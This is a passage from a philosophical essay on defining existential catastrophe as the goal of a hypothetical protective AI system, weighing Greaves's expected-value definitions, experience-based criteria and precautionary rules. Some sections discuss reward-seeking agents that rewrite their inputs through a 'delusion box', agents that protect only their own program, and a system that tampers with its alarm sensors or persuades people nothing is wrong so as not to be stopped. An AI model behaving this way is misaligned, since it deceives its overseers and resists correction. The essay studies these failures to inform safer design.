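Even when a term clearly refers to something in the new theory, people might wonder whether that thing deserves the value they placed on the original. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value.

If people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they might despair and say that heat was never real, because picturing the particles gives them no feeling of warmth. Yudkowsky would answer that heat is real and has parts. To say that only fundamental heat could be worth having is a value judgement, and nothing in physics supports it. Arbital's diamond-making agent, which cared only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, behaved as if it had made that kind of judgement.

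Consistency alone doesn't require anyone to accept the principle. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would someone who transferred the old feelings to moving particles. The Arbital article instead suggests that the second response will seem more sensible to people who haven't yet decided. A machine that already assigned no value to anything made of parts would have no reason to change, so its designers would have to build the principle in from the start.

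Yudkowsky recognises that some cases are harder. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single thing, and then learned from physics that they were different, it might not be obvious which of the two should keep that value. The principle does not help with the man and his copy either.

Yudkowsky's approach is more useful when the old goal depended on a false theory. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided to value it. After learning the truth, it would be more sensible for them to return to the liking for warmth they had before they heard of caloric than to look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. The religious order could similarly ask what concern for people had led its founders to talk about souls. De Blanc's method cannot recover these earlier concerns, because it starts from *U* and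 takes no account of why anyone chose *U*.

The Arbital article also acknowledges a danger in going back in this way. Opposition to slavery drew on the belief that God had created all souls equal. Someone who discarded every conviction with a factual mistake in its history might discard the belief in equal rights too. Yudkowsky leaves open which convictions to keep.

### Loss of expected value

Greaves builds value into the definition itself. In the version she prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys most of humanity's expected value, or at least a large fraction of it. Leaving permanence aside for now, an event *C* qualifies if

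E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*ᶜ] > *α*(E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*ˣ]).

*V* is a value function that assigns a number to each possible world (a complete way things could go). *p* is the probability of each world on a particular evaluator's evidence at a particular time, and E[*V*, *p*] is the average of *V* weighted by those probabilities. *p*ᶜ is the distribution that results from supposing that *C* happens, and *p*ˣ is the one that results from supposing *X*, that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The left side is the expected value that *C* would remove. The bracket on the right is the amount that immediate extinction would remove, which is what Greaves means by the expected value of humanity's future. *α* is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

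Because both sides are differences, *V* needs no natural zero point. Value that has nothing to do with humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet, does not affect either side.

"Supposing" has a technical sense here, which Greaves calls counterfactual imaging. Imaging moves the probability of each world in which *C* doesn't happen to worlds in which *C* does happen, according to the chance that each of those would come about if *C* happened. Ordinary conditional probability would instead tend to count strong evidence of a catastrophe as a catastrophe, as when people discover that a dictatorship has secretly become permanent. It could also make an ontological revision count as an existential catastrophe, if people found evidence for a physics in which humanity's future is far shorter. Imaging avoids this because the finding doesn't make the future any shorter.

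Suppose, for illustration, that immediate extinction has a value of 0, the best future has a value of 100, and the expected value of the future is now 80. A world dictatorship then takes over, with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If it lasts, the future is worth 5, and if people overthrow it, they go on to the best future. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The takeover removes about 93% of the expected value that immediate extinction would have removed, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe even if *α* is 90%, although it did not qualify under the definition based on the best possible future.

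The formula also avoids the problems that physics caused for the earlier definition. The chance that a quantum fluctuation would restore humanity is too small to add much to the expected value. Determinism is not a problem either, because an evaluator can be uncertain about the future even if only one future is possible. If a new theory removed the heat death, *p* would shift towards worlds with longer futures, and the formula would count the loss of those futures. De Blanc's translated utility could not reflect this change because it cannot exceed the old maximum. An infinite future would be harder to handle, because if E[*V*, *p*] were infinite, the fraction lost might have no definite value.

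### Chances above the level of physics

Greaves's formula has an odd consequence for past events. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knew about it, the probabilities of 2023 already take it into account, so supposing that it happened changes nothing. Greaves replies that one could use the probabilities from before the event, but she also considers a definition that avoids the difficulty by using objective chances. Let *p*₁ be the chances at time *t*₁ and *p*₂ the chances at a later time *t*₂. An existential catastrophe occurs between those times if

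E[*V*, *p*₁] − E[*V*, *p*₂] > *α*(E[*V*, *p*₁] − E[*V*, *p*₁ˣ]),

where *p*₁ˣ is the result of imaging *p*₁ on immediate extinction. (Greaves's printed formula has *t*₂ in the last term, but her explanation of the symbols has *t*₁.) Expected value can fall in this sense without anyone having evidence that it has fallen.

These chances cannot be the chances of microphysics, which would all be 0 or 1 if microphysics were deterministic. Some philosophers hold that there are no other chances. Greaves disagrees because, in a useful sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads whatever the fundamental laws are. She also mentions President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. Chances like these come from theories at a much higher level than microphysics, perhaps the ones people use to describe the ordinary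 world. A definition that uses them should survive most changes in physics, since the move from classical to quantum physics did not change a coin's chance of landing heads.

Greaves's doubt is about which higher-level theory should provide the chances. Chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences are all above microphysics, and she asks what makes any one of them special. One level may turn out to be special, or the concept of existential catastrophe may be relative to a level, so that an event could be an existential catastrophe at one level but not at another. She finds both answers plausible but in need of development. She leans towards evidential probabilities because relativity to levels makes the alternative "unhelpfully complicated", though she says others could reasonably choose differently.

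In the pathogen example, humanity's chance of surviving the upload could depend on the level of description. It would be 99% under a psychology that treats minds as patterns and zero under a biology that follows organisms, though the two theories could agree completely about microphysics. Moving to a higher level protects the definition from changes in physics, but it doesn't settle what a person is.

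### Evaluative and descriptive definitions

Both formulas are evaluative, because *V* measures how good a world is. Extinction-based definitions are purely descriptive, meaning they use no evaluative concepts. Greaves knows of no other purely descriptive definitions in the literature.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. Greaves replies that researchers can keep the concept evaluative and make separate, more descriptive studies of the events most likely to fall under it. Another possible advantage of a descriptive definition is that people with different values could agree about which events are existential catastrophes, even if they disagreed about how bad these are. With an evaluative definition, they could agree about how bad existential catastrophes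 are but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves does not think either arrangement is clearly better for discussion.

Greaves does see a use for adding descriptive conditions to an evaluative definition, and permanence is her main example. A powerful sadist might create an astronomical number of people this century who live in unrelieved torment and have no descendants, with everything returning to normal after 2200. If there were enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as great as in human extinction. Greaves says we might still want to exclude this case, because none of the dangers people actually worry about is both enormous and brief, and a narrower definition would focus attention on those dangers.

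Each added condition makes the definition more informative but narrows its scope. It also makes the definition depend on its authors' beliefs about which dangers are realistic, and those beliefs can change. If a later technology made brief suffering on an astronomical scale possible, a system whose goal included the permanence condition would not count that suffering as an existential catastrophe.

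### The value function needs an ontology too

The wording of Greaves's definition can stay the same through every ontological revision because the difficult questions arise in calculating *V*. If *V* is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, calculating it requires knowing which beings have welfare, and the functional and biological views differ on whether computer minds do. *V* applies to possible worlds rather than to the states of one theory, which makes it more general than de Blanc's *U*. But anyone who calculates *V* has to describe those worlds in some vocabulary, which can become outdated as *U*'s did.

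Suppose the protective system expects to move people into the shelters, so that the expected value of humanity's future is 0.94, with survival worth 1 and extinction 0. It then considers uploading everyone. Suppose also that the three theories of persons are different ways the world might be, and that "humanity" still means us. With 60% credence in the functional view, uploading has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59. This is a loss of about 37% of the expected value, which is not an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50%. If the credence fell to 45%, with no change to the computers or the people, the loss would be about 53%, and the same upload would be an existential catastrophe.

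This calculation is still a simplification, because it treats *V* as given. Many philosophers would say that a theory of persons, if true, is true in every possible world. Uncertainty about uploading would then be uncertainty about *V* itself, which the formula does not represent.

The choice of *V* also affects the benchmark. Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who reject this would need a different benchmark. If extinction were an improvement, perhaps because humans do so much harm to other animals, the bracket on the right of the formula would be negative, so an event that changed nothing would satisfy the inequality.

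Defenders of the evaluative definition can reply that the difficulty belongs in *V*. Whether a computer mind has welfare is a real question, and a definition that leaves it open is better than one that answers it wrongly. Supporters of the functional and biological views can use the same concept and say exactly where they disagree, which serves Greaves's purpose of making discussion clearer. Defenders can also use Yudkowsky's principle to adapt *V* to the simpler revisions, in which a valued thing merely turns out to have parts. A protective system needs more than this, because it has to assign some value to the computer minds before it can decide whether to upload anyone.

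The system also needs to be able to recognise dangers. An instruction to prevent large losses of expected value doesn't mention pathogens, wars or dictatorships, and a system could understand every symbol in the formula without recognising any of them as a danger. Drawing on Greaves's reply about scientific research, the designers could keep the evaluative definition as the goal and add a descriptive list of dangers, which they would revise as theories changed. This would work well for pandemics, whose harm does not depend on any disputed theory of persons. But it would not settle whether universal uploading belongs on the list or is a way of escaping the dangers on it.

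## Criteria tied to what human beings experience

The designers of a protective system could also define its goal in terms of everyday life instead of theory. Whatever physicists say next, people will still be in pain or not, recognizably alive or dead to those who know them, and free or confined. Writers who lived through the Black Death knew nothing of bacteria, and some blamed the planets, but a modern reader still understands a record that half a town had died. A criterion based on such facts would need no map between ontologies, because none of its terms would belong to a theory that scientists might replace. The proposal assumes that everyday concepts, which have outlasted several theories of matter, will continue to do so.

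The criterion could refer to the system's own sensor readings, to what people consciously feel, or to facts about their lives that anyone can check.

### The system's own sensors

As de Blanc notes, an agent whose goal refers only to its percepts never faces an ontological crisis. In the corridor example, the goal would be to receive the reading that the right end produces. The agent could discover a fifth place without having to decide which place was the old fourth one. AIXI works this way, since it maximises the numbers that arrive through its reward channel.

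This holds only while the agent keeps the same sensors. Whenever a protective system replaced its cameras, someone would have to decide which new readings corresponded to the old ones.

The agent can also satisfy such a goal by taking control of the sensor. Arbital's agent, for example, could show its webcam pictures of diamonds, and a system with the goal of seeing healthy people could show its camera old photographs of them.

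Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this temptation by imagining a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the world produces an observation *o*, and the agent receives *d*(*o*), where *d* is a program that the agent can rewrite as part of its action. At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would rewrite *d*, assuming the agents have unlimited computing power and have learned that the box probably exists.

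A reward-seeking agent would. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent can program the box to deliver 1 at every step. Let *p* be its credence that it has a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would receive perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

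*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

The threshold falls as the honest rewards get worse, from about 91% when *r* is 0.9 to about 67% when *r* is 0.5. For a protective system, the box would therefore be most attractive during a pandemic or a war.

A goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when its observations meet some condition, and this utility is halved for each step of delay. If the real work takes 12 steps and a box can produce suitable observations in 2, the agent uses the box once its credence that it has one exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Making the world safe would take many steps, so such an agent would try the box even if it thought it very unlikely that it had one.

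An agent that tries to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. The only exception is the knowledge-seeking agent. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal one would not use the box consistently, because the box hides the complicated world it wants to learn about. But an agent that wants only to learn has no reason to prefer a world with living people in it, and might learn a lot from an epidemic.

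The reward-seeking agent becomes more worrying if events in the world can damage its code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal agent of this kind behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own program. It already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is damaged. The box can replace the reward and let all other information through, so a protective system with this design could remain well informed about the world and use the information to protect only itself.

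These arguments are informal and concern idealised agents that nobody could build. But the fault they describe comes only from the goal, and more intelligence would make it worse.

One remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world. An agent that knew it was looking at photographs would then gain nothing from them. But *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent would need an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A model of the world is also an ontology, so an agent with this kind of goal would again have to identify human beings in a description that might change.

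### Conscious experience

The criterion could instead refer to what people feel. According to mental state theories of well-being, only how our experiences feel can be good or bad for us in itself. The best known is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that made present and future people's experiences far worse, or far fewer, than they could have been. Putting photographs in front of a camera would not help a system meet this criterion, because it would not make anyone feel better.

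A system could still control what people feel. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. Once inside, they forget having entered. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes in full, they stay for life. If only experience matters, a system could do its job very well by connecting everyone to such machines, which would amount to giving humanity a delusion box.

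Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter the experience machine, and most do. In a survey of 79 people described in Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), only 16% said they would enter. But they may have refused for reasons other than the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

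People may also prefer the life they already have. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the story. Participants imagined learning that they had always lived in a machine, and chose whether to leave it. If real life meant a maximum security prison, 87% would stay, compared with 50% if it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's machine is not evidence that people value contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this conclusion by citing the 13% who chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which people had an obvious reason to stay.

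Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking 82 people about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% chose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would also be much happier there, and someone can think that reality matters but that enough pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore gave 81 people, recruited online, a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Only eight chose the machine, and seven of them said they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

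| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven, same report | Take a pill that gives pleasure but leaves perception unchanged | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine, when real life is a prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in a machine, when real life is luxury in Monaco | 50% |
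| Weijers | Boris, with more happiness in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal happiness | 10% |

Rowland offered no option for people who thought the two lives equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious mistake. But participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A better objection, which the encyclopedia raises against all comparisons of this type, is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters has a reason to choose it. Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much. The 54.5% in Weijers's study suggests that many people don't give it very much.

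The fact that most people value reality does not prove that reality is valuable, which is what philosophers usually want to know. It bears more directly on the goal of protecting what people care about, because most people seem to care about something that a criterion based only on experience leaves out. Their views could change, however. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences.

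We can also learn little from the surveys about what would happen if everyone entered. Weijers and Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, which are much of what would matter if all of humanity were in the machines. Nobody would be left outside to raise children or switch the machines off.

The criterion also depends on a theory of persons. The philosopher Ben Bramble has suggested that a machine that erased enough memory might replace a person's consciousness with a different one, which would mean that the original person had died. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the story implicitly rules this out. That reply is fair for a thought experiment, but a protective system would have to determine whether the people who entered a real machine had survived.

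### If experience is an illusion

An experience-based criterion assumes that the concept of experience will survive every change of theory. Illusionists, among them the philosophers Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, deny that conscious experience exists in the sense most people have in mind. When a man touches a hot stove, his brain enters a state that makes him pull his hand away, cry out and avoid stoves in future. He also has the impression that this state has a private feel that no description could capture, and illusionists hold that this impression is false.

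If illusionism is true, the private feel of pain does not exist, and a goal that refers to it has the same problem as the religious order's goal of protecting souls. Illusionists do not conclude that torture is harmless. They can say that "pain" refers to the state that makes people cry out, which we have always had reason to prevent. Yudkowsky's principle that learning what something consists of should not by default change what we value would support them. But this rebinds the goal to that state, and the appeal to experience was supposed to make rebinding unnecessary.

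The rebinding also affects whether uploading counts as survival. If pain is whatever plays a certain role in a mind, a computer copy could be in pain in the same sense as anyone else. A system that adopted illusionism could therefore start to treat uploading as survival without learning anything new about computers.

Defenders of the criterion might reply, as Chalmers does about many mental concepts, that we grasp "experience" directly and that its meaning does not shift to fit a new theory. If experience exists, this would make the word unusually stable for use in a definition. But if illusionists are right that it does not exist, the word could not be reinterpreted to refer to something else. Illusionism is a minority view, but a protective goal has to remain usable for much longer than majority views in philosophy last.

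### Animals and artificial minds

If the criterion covers only human experience, we don't have to decide which other beings are conscious, but we leave out their suffering. If the victims of Greaves's sadist were conscious computer minds, human experience would be unaffected, so the event would not count as a catastrophe of any size.

Counting only human experience can also classify a future as a catastrophe when it need not be one. From the impartial standpoint, flourishing computer minds could replace us without a catastrophe. Greaves adds that even a takeover by AI without sentience need not be a catastrophe, if the AI went on to create many other beings whose lives went well. Under the restriction to human experience, both futures are as bad as an empty universe.

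Extending the criterion to every conscious being would fix both faults, but the system would then need a theory of consciousness and a way to decide how much to care about minds that only partly resemble ours. Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees, which can plan and show empathy but lack recursive language, which lets a speaker put one sentence inside another. Even if we knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain, we would still have to make a value judgement about whether to treat it as a person.

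### A sample criterion in everyday terms

A human-scale description uses more than feelings. It also includes facts such as whether a woman can leave her house or whether a town has any children. The following criterion is an illustration. An existential catastrophe has occurred if at least one of these conditions no longer holds for most of humanity and people cannot restore it:

1. **Survival:** people are alive, as those who know them would judge, and they are not dying out.
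2. **Health:** people can eat, sleep, move and think without severe and lasting pain or illness.
3. **Freedom:** people can travel, speak and refuse orders without facing prison or violence.
4. **Reproduction:** people who want children can have and raise them, and so can those children in their turn.
5. **Ability to change course:** people can replace their rulers and reverse large collective decisions, including the decision to use a protective system.

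The criterion correctly classifies connecting everyone to the experience machine as a catastrophe, because people inside could not leave or change course, however happy they were. It also distinguishes the machine from the sealed shelters in the pathogen example, which would restrict people's freedom but let them regain it by leaving when the outbreak was over.

The criterion works less well for lost potential. One of Greaves's examples of an existential catastrophe without extinction is a nuclear war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. These survivors might be healthy and free, raise children and choose their own leaders, so all five conditions could hold even though the future had lost most of its value. In another example, climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, but humanity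 lasts as long as it otherwise would have. The additional people a larger population would have included are never born, so the conditions cannot be assessed for them.

A sixth condition could require humanity to remain able to grow and to rebuild its technology. But to decide whether people had permanently lost this ability, the system would have to predict what they could achieve over millions of years, and their neighbours could not check that prediction by looking at their lives.

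### Gradual uploading

Uploading by brain scan happens all at once, which gives people a moment to object, but a slower method would offer no such moment. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of each person's body, including the brain, every month with artificial parts that do the same job. Patients go home after each operation, recognise their children and return to work. After 100 months no living tissue remains, and each patient is a computer in an artificial body.

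The patients' families would say at every stage that the patients were alive, so the survival condition would hold throughout. That is the right answer on the functional view, but the condition gives it without any argument for that view. On the biological view of mind, experience must have faded or stopped at some point during those 100 months, although the patients never reported it. On animalism, the organisms ceased to exist. Adding "and have living bodies" to the condition would reverse its answer, much as adding a pulse requirement to the role of "person" would.

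If everyone underwent the operations, "those who know them" would all be computers by the last month, and each would vouch for the others. Arbital describes a similar difficulty for an agent that asks its programmers what to do when it is unsure. The agent's definition of a programmer may belong to its old ontology, so that it can no longer tell whom to ask. The human-scale criterion relies on human witnesses, so a system that used it would first have to settle whether the uploaded witnesses were human.

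The condition on changing course could avoid the dispute. Nobody could turn the artificial bodies back into living ones, so uploading everyone would fail this condition whichever theory of persons is true. In the pathogen example, the system would then choose the shelters, even if the functional view was correct and uploading was safer. Read strictly, however, the condition would also forbid a permanent genetic change that all parents had chosen for their children to end a painful disease. To permit the genetic change and forbid the upload, the designers would have to say what makes one irreversible change worse than another. The obvious answer is that uploading might end the person, but that answer depends on the theories the condition was meant to avoid.

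### A dictatorship that nobody knows is permanent

Greaves describes a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else may go on hoping until humanity ends, and their hope is rational given the evidence they have.

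In a second world, the resistance will overthrow an equally grim dictatorship after 30 years. Until then, people in both worlds could feel the same and give the same answers to any question about their lives. In both, they would say that they were not free but could still change course, though only in the second world would they be right about the second point. Feelings can show that something is wrong but not that it is permanent, and permanence is what makes the first dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

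Judging by people's feelings can also put the catastrophe on the wrong date. Suppose the public eventually learns the truth. That may be the worst day of their lives, but Greaves holds that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over and that people are only now learning of it. Her method of imaging gives this result. A system that judged by people's feelings would treat the discovery as a further disaster, and could prevent it by keeping the secret.

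The case becomes harder if the rulers are kind. A regime could leave people comfortable and almost entirely free while quietly defeating any attempt to replace it. If nobody made a serious attempt, people would feel no loss.

### Informed judgement

Defenders of a human-scale criterion can reply that the relevant judgement is the one people would make if they knew the facts, so the criterion does not have to depend on what they notice. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. His days feel the same as those of a man who is really loved. But if he found out, he would say his life had been going badly, and he could say so without any theory of physics or mind.

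This reply works against secret lock-in. The inner circle knows that nobody can ever remove the regime, and can say so in words that any citizen would understand. Citizens therefore have the concepts to understand their situation but lack evidence of it. Greaves similarly argues, about definitions based on objective chance, that the true everyday-level description of the world would include the regime's technology and its consequences, whether or not anyone could know about them.

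The drawback is that people can no longer check the result for themselves. A system might announce that a government was permanently entrenched, and act against it, based on evidence that only the system could assess. Citizens would have to trust the system, although the main attraction of everyday terms was that they made such trust unnecessary.

The reply is much less helpful for uploading. The businessman needs only to learn what his family says when he is out of the room, but a patient's daughter could learn everything about the artificial parts and their signals and still not know whether her father felt anything. If the facts she is supposed to know include whether he is conscious, the criterion assumes an answer to the question it was meant to avoid. If those facts exclude his consciousness, well-informed people will disagree, as philosophers who know the same science do now.

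### An alarm instead of a goal

Designers could also give the system a different goal, such as preventing the loss of expected value, as in Greaves's definition, and use the criterion to interrupt it. The system would have to stop and wait for people to investigate whenever one of the five conditions began to fail.

A criterion can be a useful alarm without being a correct definition. The alarm would sound when people entered the sealed shelters, and someone would then confirm that they could leave. In secret lock-in, it would sound at the takeover, when people lost their freedom, even if nobody knew that the loss was permanent. An alarm can also combine tests that a definition could not. During gradual uploading, one sensor could detect when patients stopped recognising their families and another when their hearts stopped beating. If only the second sounded, people would have to decide whether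 the patients were still alive, but they could do so before everyone had the operation. People using the criterion as a goal would have to decide in advance which test mattered.

The alarm would have to sound early, because nobody could respond once people had died out or lost all power to resist. An early warning depends on forecasts, so the system would still need theories about pathogens, governments and machines, but mistakes in those theories would be easier to correct than mistakes in the goal.

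The system must also have no reason to silence the alarm. If stopping would prevent it from achieving its goal, it could gain by tampering with the sensors or persuading people that nothing was wrong. This could happen without hostility to people. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, for example, rewrites its inputs only because doing so brings more reward. The alarm avoids making everyday facts the target of the system's efforts only if the system has no reason to resist being stopped.

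| Criterion | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system's percepts | A pattern of sensor readings | The people in front of the sensors |
| Human conscious experience | How people's lives feel, if experience is what they take it to be | Contact with reality, unnoticed loss of freedom, animals and artificial minds |
| Human-scale description | The lives, health and liberty of people whom others can recognise as people | Futures in which fewer people are born or civilisation never recovers, and whether a gradually uploaded person still exists |

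## Requiring that an action be acceptable under every candidate ontology

None of the approaches so far settles whether uploading everyone would be survival or extinction, but a protective system might act well without knowing. A hunter who can't tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a person holds fire. Designers could likewise restrict the system to actions that are acceptable whichever candidate ontology is true.

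### The rule

Let *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on be the candidate ontologies, and let *cᵢ* be the system's credence in *Oᵢ*. *Kᵢ* is the event that counts as an existential catastrophe if *Oᵢ* is true, and *Pᵢ*(*Kᵢ* | *x*) is the probability of that event, according to *Oᵢ*, if the system takes action *x*. The every-ontology rule has two settings, a floor *f* and a limit *ℓ*. It allows *x* only if

*Pᵢ*(*Kᵢ* | *x*) < *ℓ* for every *Oᵢ* with *cᵢ* > *f*.

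The credence floor excludes ontologies that are almost certainly false. The risk limit is above zero because every action carries some risk. Above the floor, an ontology's credence makes no further difference, so one with a credence of 2% can rule out an action as easily as one with 60%.

In the pathogen example, a floor of 1% means that all three theories of persons count. With a limit of 8%, the rule allows only sheltering. This seems sensible, since the system has 40% credence in theories on which uploading would kill everyone. With a limit of 5%, the rule allows nothing, not even waiting.

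Suppose the system also considers a far-fetched theory on which consciousness depends on an undiscovered field that cannot pass through the walls of a sealed shelter. People in the shelters would keep walking and talking but would permanently stop feeling anything. A computer in the open could pick up the field as well as a brain does, so uploading would carry only the usual 1% risk. Nothing supports this theory, but reports of feeling happy from people in shelters would not refute it. If the system gives the theory a credence of 2%, taken from the functional view, sheltering is no longer allowed.

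| Response | Highest risk on the original three theories | Allowed with a limit of 8%? | Allowed with a limit of 5%? | Highest risk with the field theory added | Allowed with a limit of 8%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10% | No | No | 10% | No |
| Shelter | 6% | Yes | No | Certain extinction | No |
| Upload everyone | Certain extinction | No | No | Certain extinction | No |

### Vague terms, unknown odds and disputed sentience

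Philosophers use a similar test for vague words. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but people could draw one in many reasonable places. According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. It is false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. "He is bald or he is not bald" is therefore true of a borderline man, although neither half is true.

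The every-ontology rule has the same peculiarity. With the field theory added and a limit of 8%, the field theory allows uploading, the functional view allows both sheltering and uploading, and the other two theories allow sheltering. "Some response is acceptable" is therefore true on every theory, but no response is acceptable on all four.

The designers can exclude the field theory only by finding it too improbable. The theory makes a claim about what produces consciousness, and such a claim can be true even if it conflicts with everything people would ordinarily say. If the only problem were that "person" is vague, the comparison with "bald" would give the designers another way to exclude the theory. A reasonable way of making "bald" precise can't apply the word to a man with a full head of hair. Likewise, a reasonable way of making "person" precise can't deny that someone talking with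 friends in a shelter is a living person.

Economists have a related rule for choices in which the probabilities are unknown. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because the chance of red is known to be one third while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", and no single probability distribution justifies both preferences. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler explained such choices by giving the chooser a set of priors, meaning several probability distributions instead of one. The chooser calculates the expected utility of each option under every prior and picks the option whose lowest result is highest. This rule favors red over black, because their lowest chances of winning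 are one third and zero. It also favors "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because their lowest chances are two thirds and one third.

Applied to ontologies, this maximin rule would always select an action. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the lowest expected values under the original three theories are 0.90 for waiting, 0.94 for sheltering and 0 for uploading, so the system would choose the shelters without needing a limit. If the field theory were added, the lowest value for sheltering would fall to 0, and the system would wait. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's priors assign probabilities to the same outcomes, and the chooser values each outcome the same way under every prior, whereas the theories of persons disagree about whether a world full of computer copies counts as survival at all.

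In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a precautionary approach to animals and other beings whose sentience is disputed. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is good enough to show what might harm it and which precautions would help. He argues that society should protect sentience candidates with precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for scientists to agree on a theory of consciousness. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate.

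Birch's approach is more flexible than the every-ontology rule. Under his approach, the field theory would not qualify as a realistic possibility, because no evidence supports it. A theory that does qualify gives people a reason to take precautions, which they can weigh against the downsides, but it doesn't automatically forbid anything.

Precaution about sentience can also support more than one policy on computer minds. If people don't know whether a computer copy of a person is sentient, they should neither delete it carelessly nor let it take the place of a living person. A cautious society could follow both policies by protecting any copies that exist while refusing to upload its whole population.

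### Pessimistic agents

AI researchers have proved some results about rules of this kind. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 and considers many possible models of its environment. It selects models in descending order of credence until their combined credence exceeds a threshold *β*. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. Such an agent would avoid exploring, so it can also ask a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, to act for it.

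The main theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. Among the agent's models is one that agrees with the true model until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, no evidence can count against this alarming model without counting equally against the true one. If the alarming model is among those the agent considers, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else. If every option has a worst-case value of zero, it asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes *E* before the mentor does is at least

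1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*,

where *w* is the agent's initial credence in the alarming model. (Cohen and Hutter write *w* as a product of two terms.)

The designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it. But the proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent started with, and that a program can recognise *E* from the agent's history within certain limits of time and memory. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If *w* is one in a million and the designers want a 95% guarantee, the agent must consider models that together hold all but one part in 20 million of its credence. The proof would then depend on the agent taking very far-fetched models seriously.

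Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a similar result without relying on the worst case. Their agent averages over its models, but its designers make it assign some probability to rewards as low as −*L*, although actual rewards never fall below 0. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new therefore appears to risk a large loss for little gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or less. If *L* is large enough, the agent never causes a new event before a mentor does. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The agent isn't computable in practice. It also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it avoids some harmless actions.

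Both designs would give an awkward result in the pathogen case. Nobody has ever sealed all of humanity in shelters or uploaded everyone, so a sufficiently cautious agent of either design would leave both options to its mentor.

### The most cautious plausible theory

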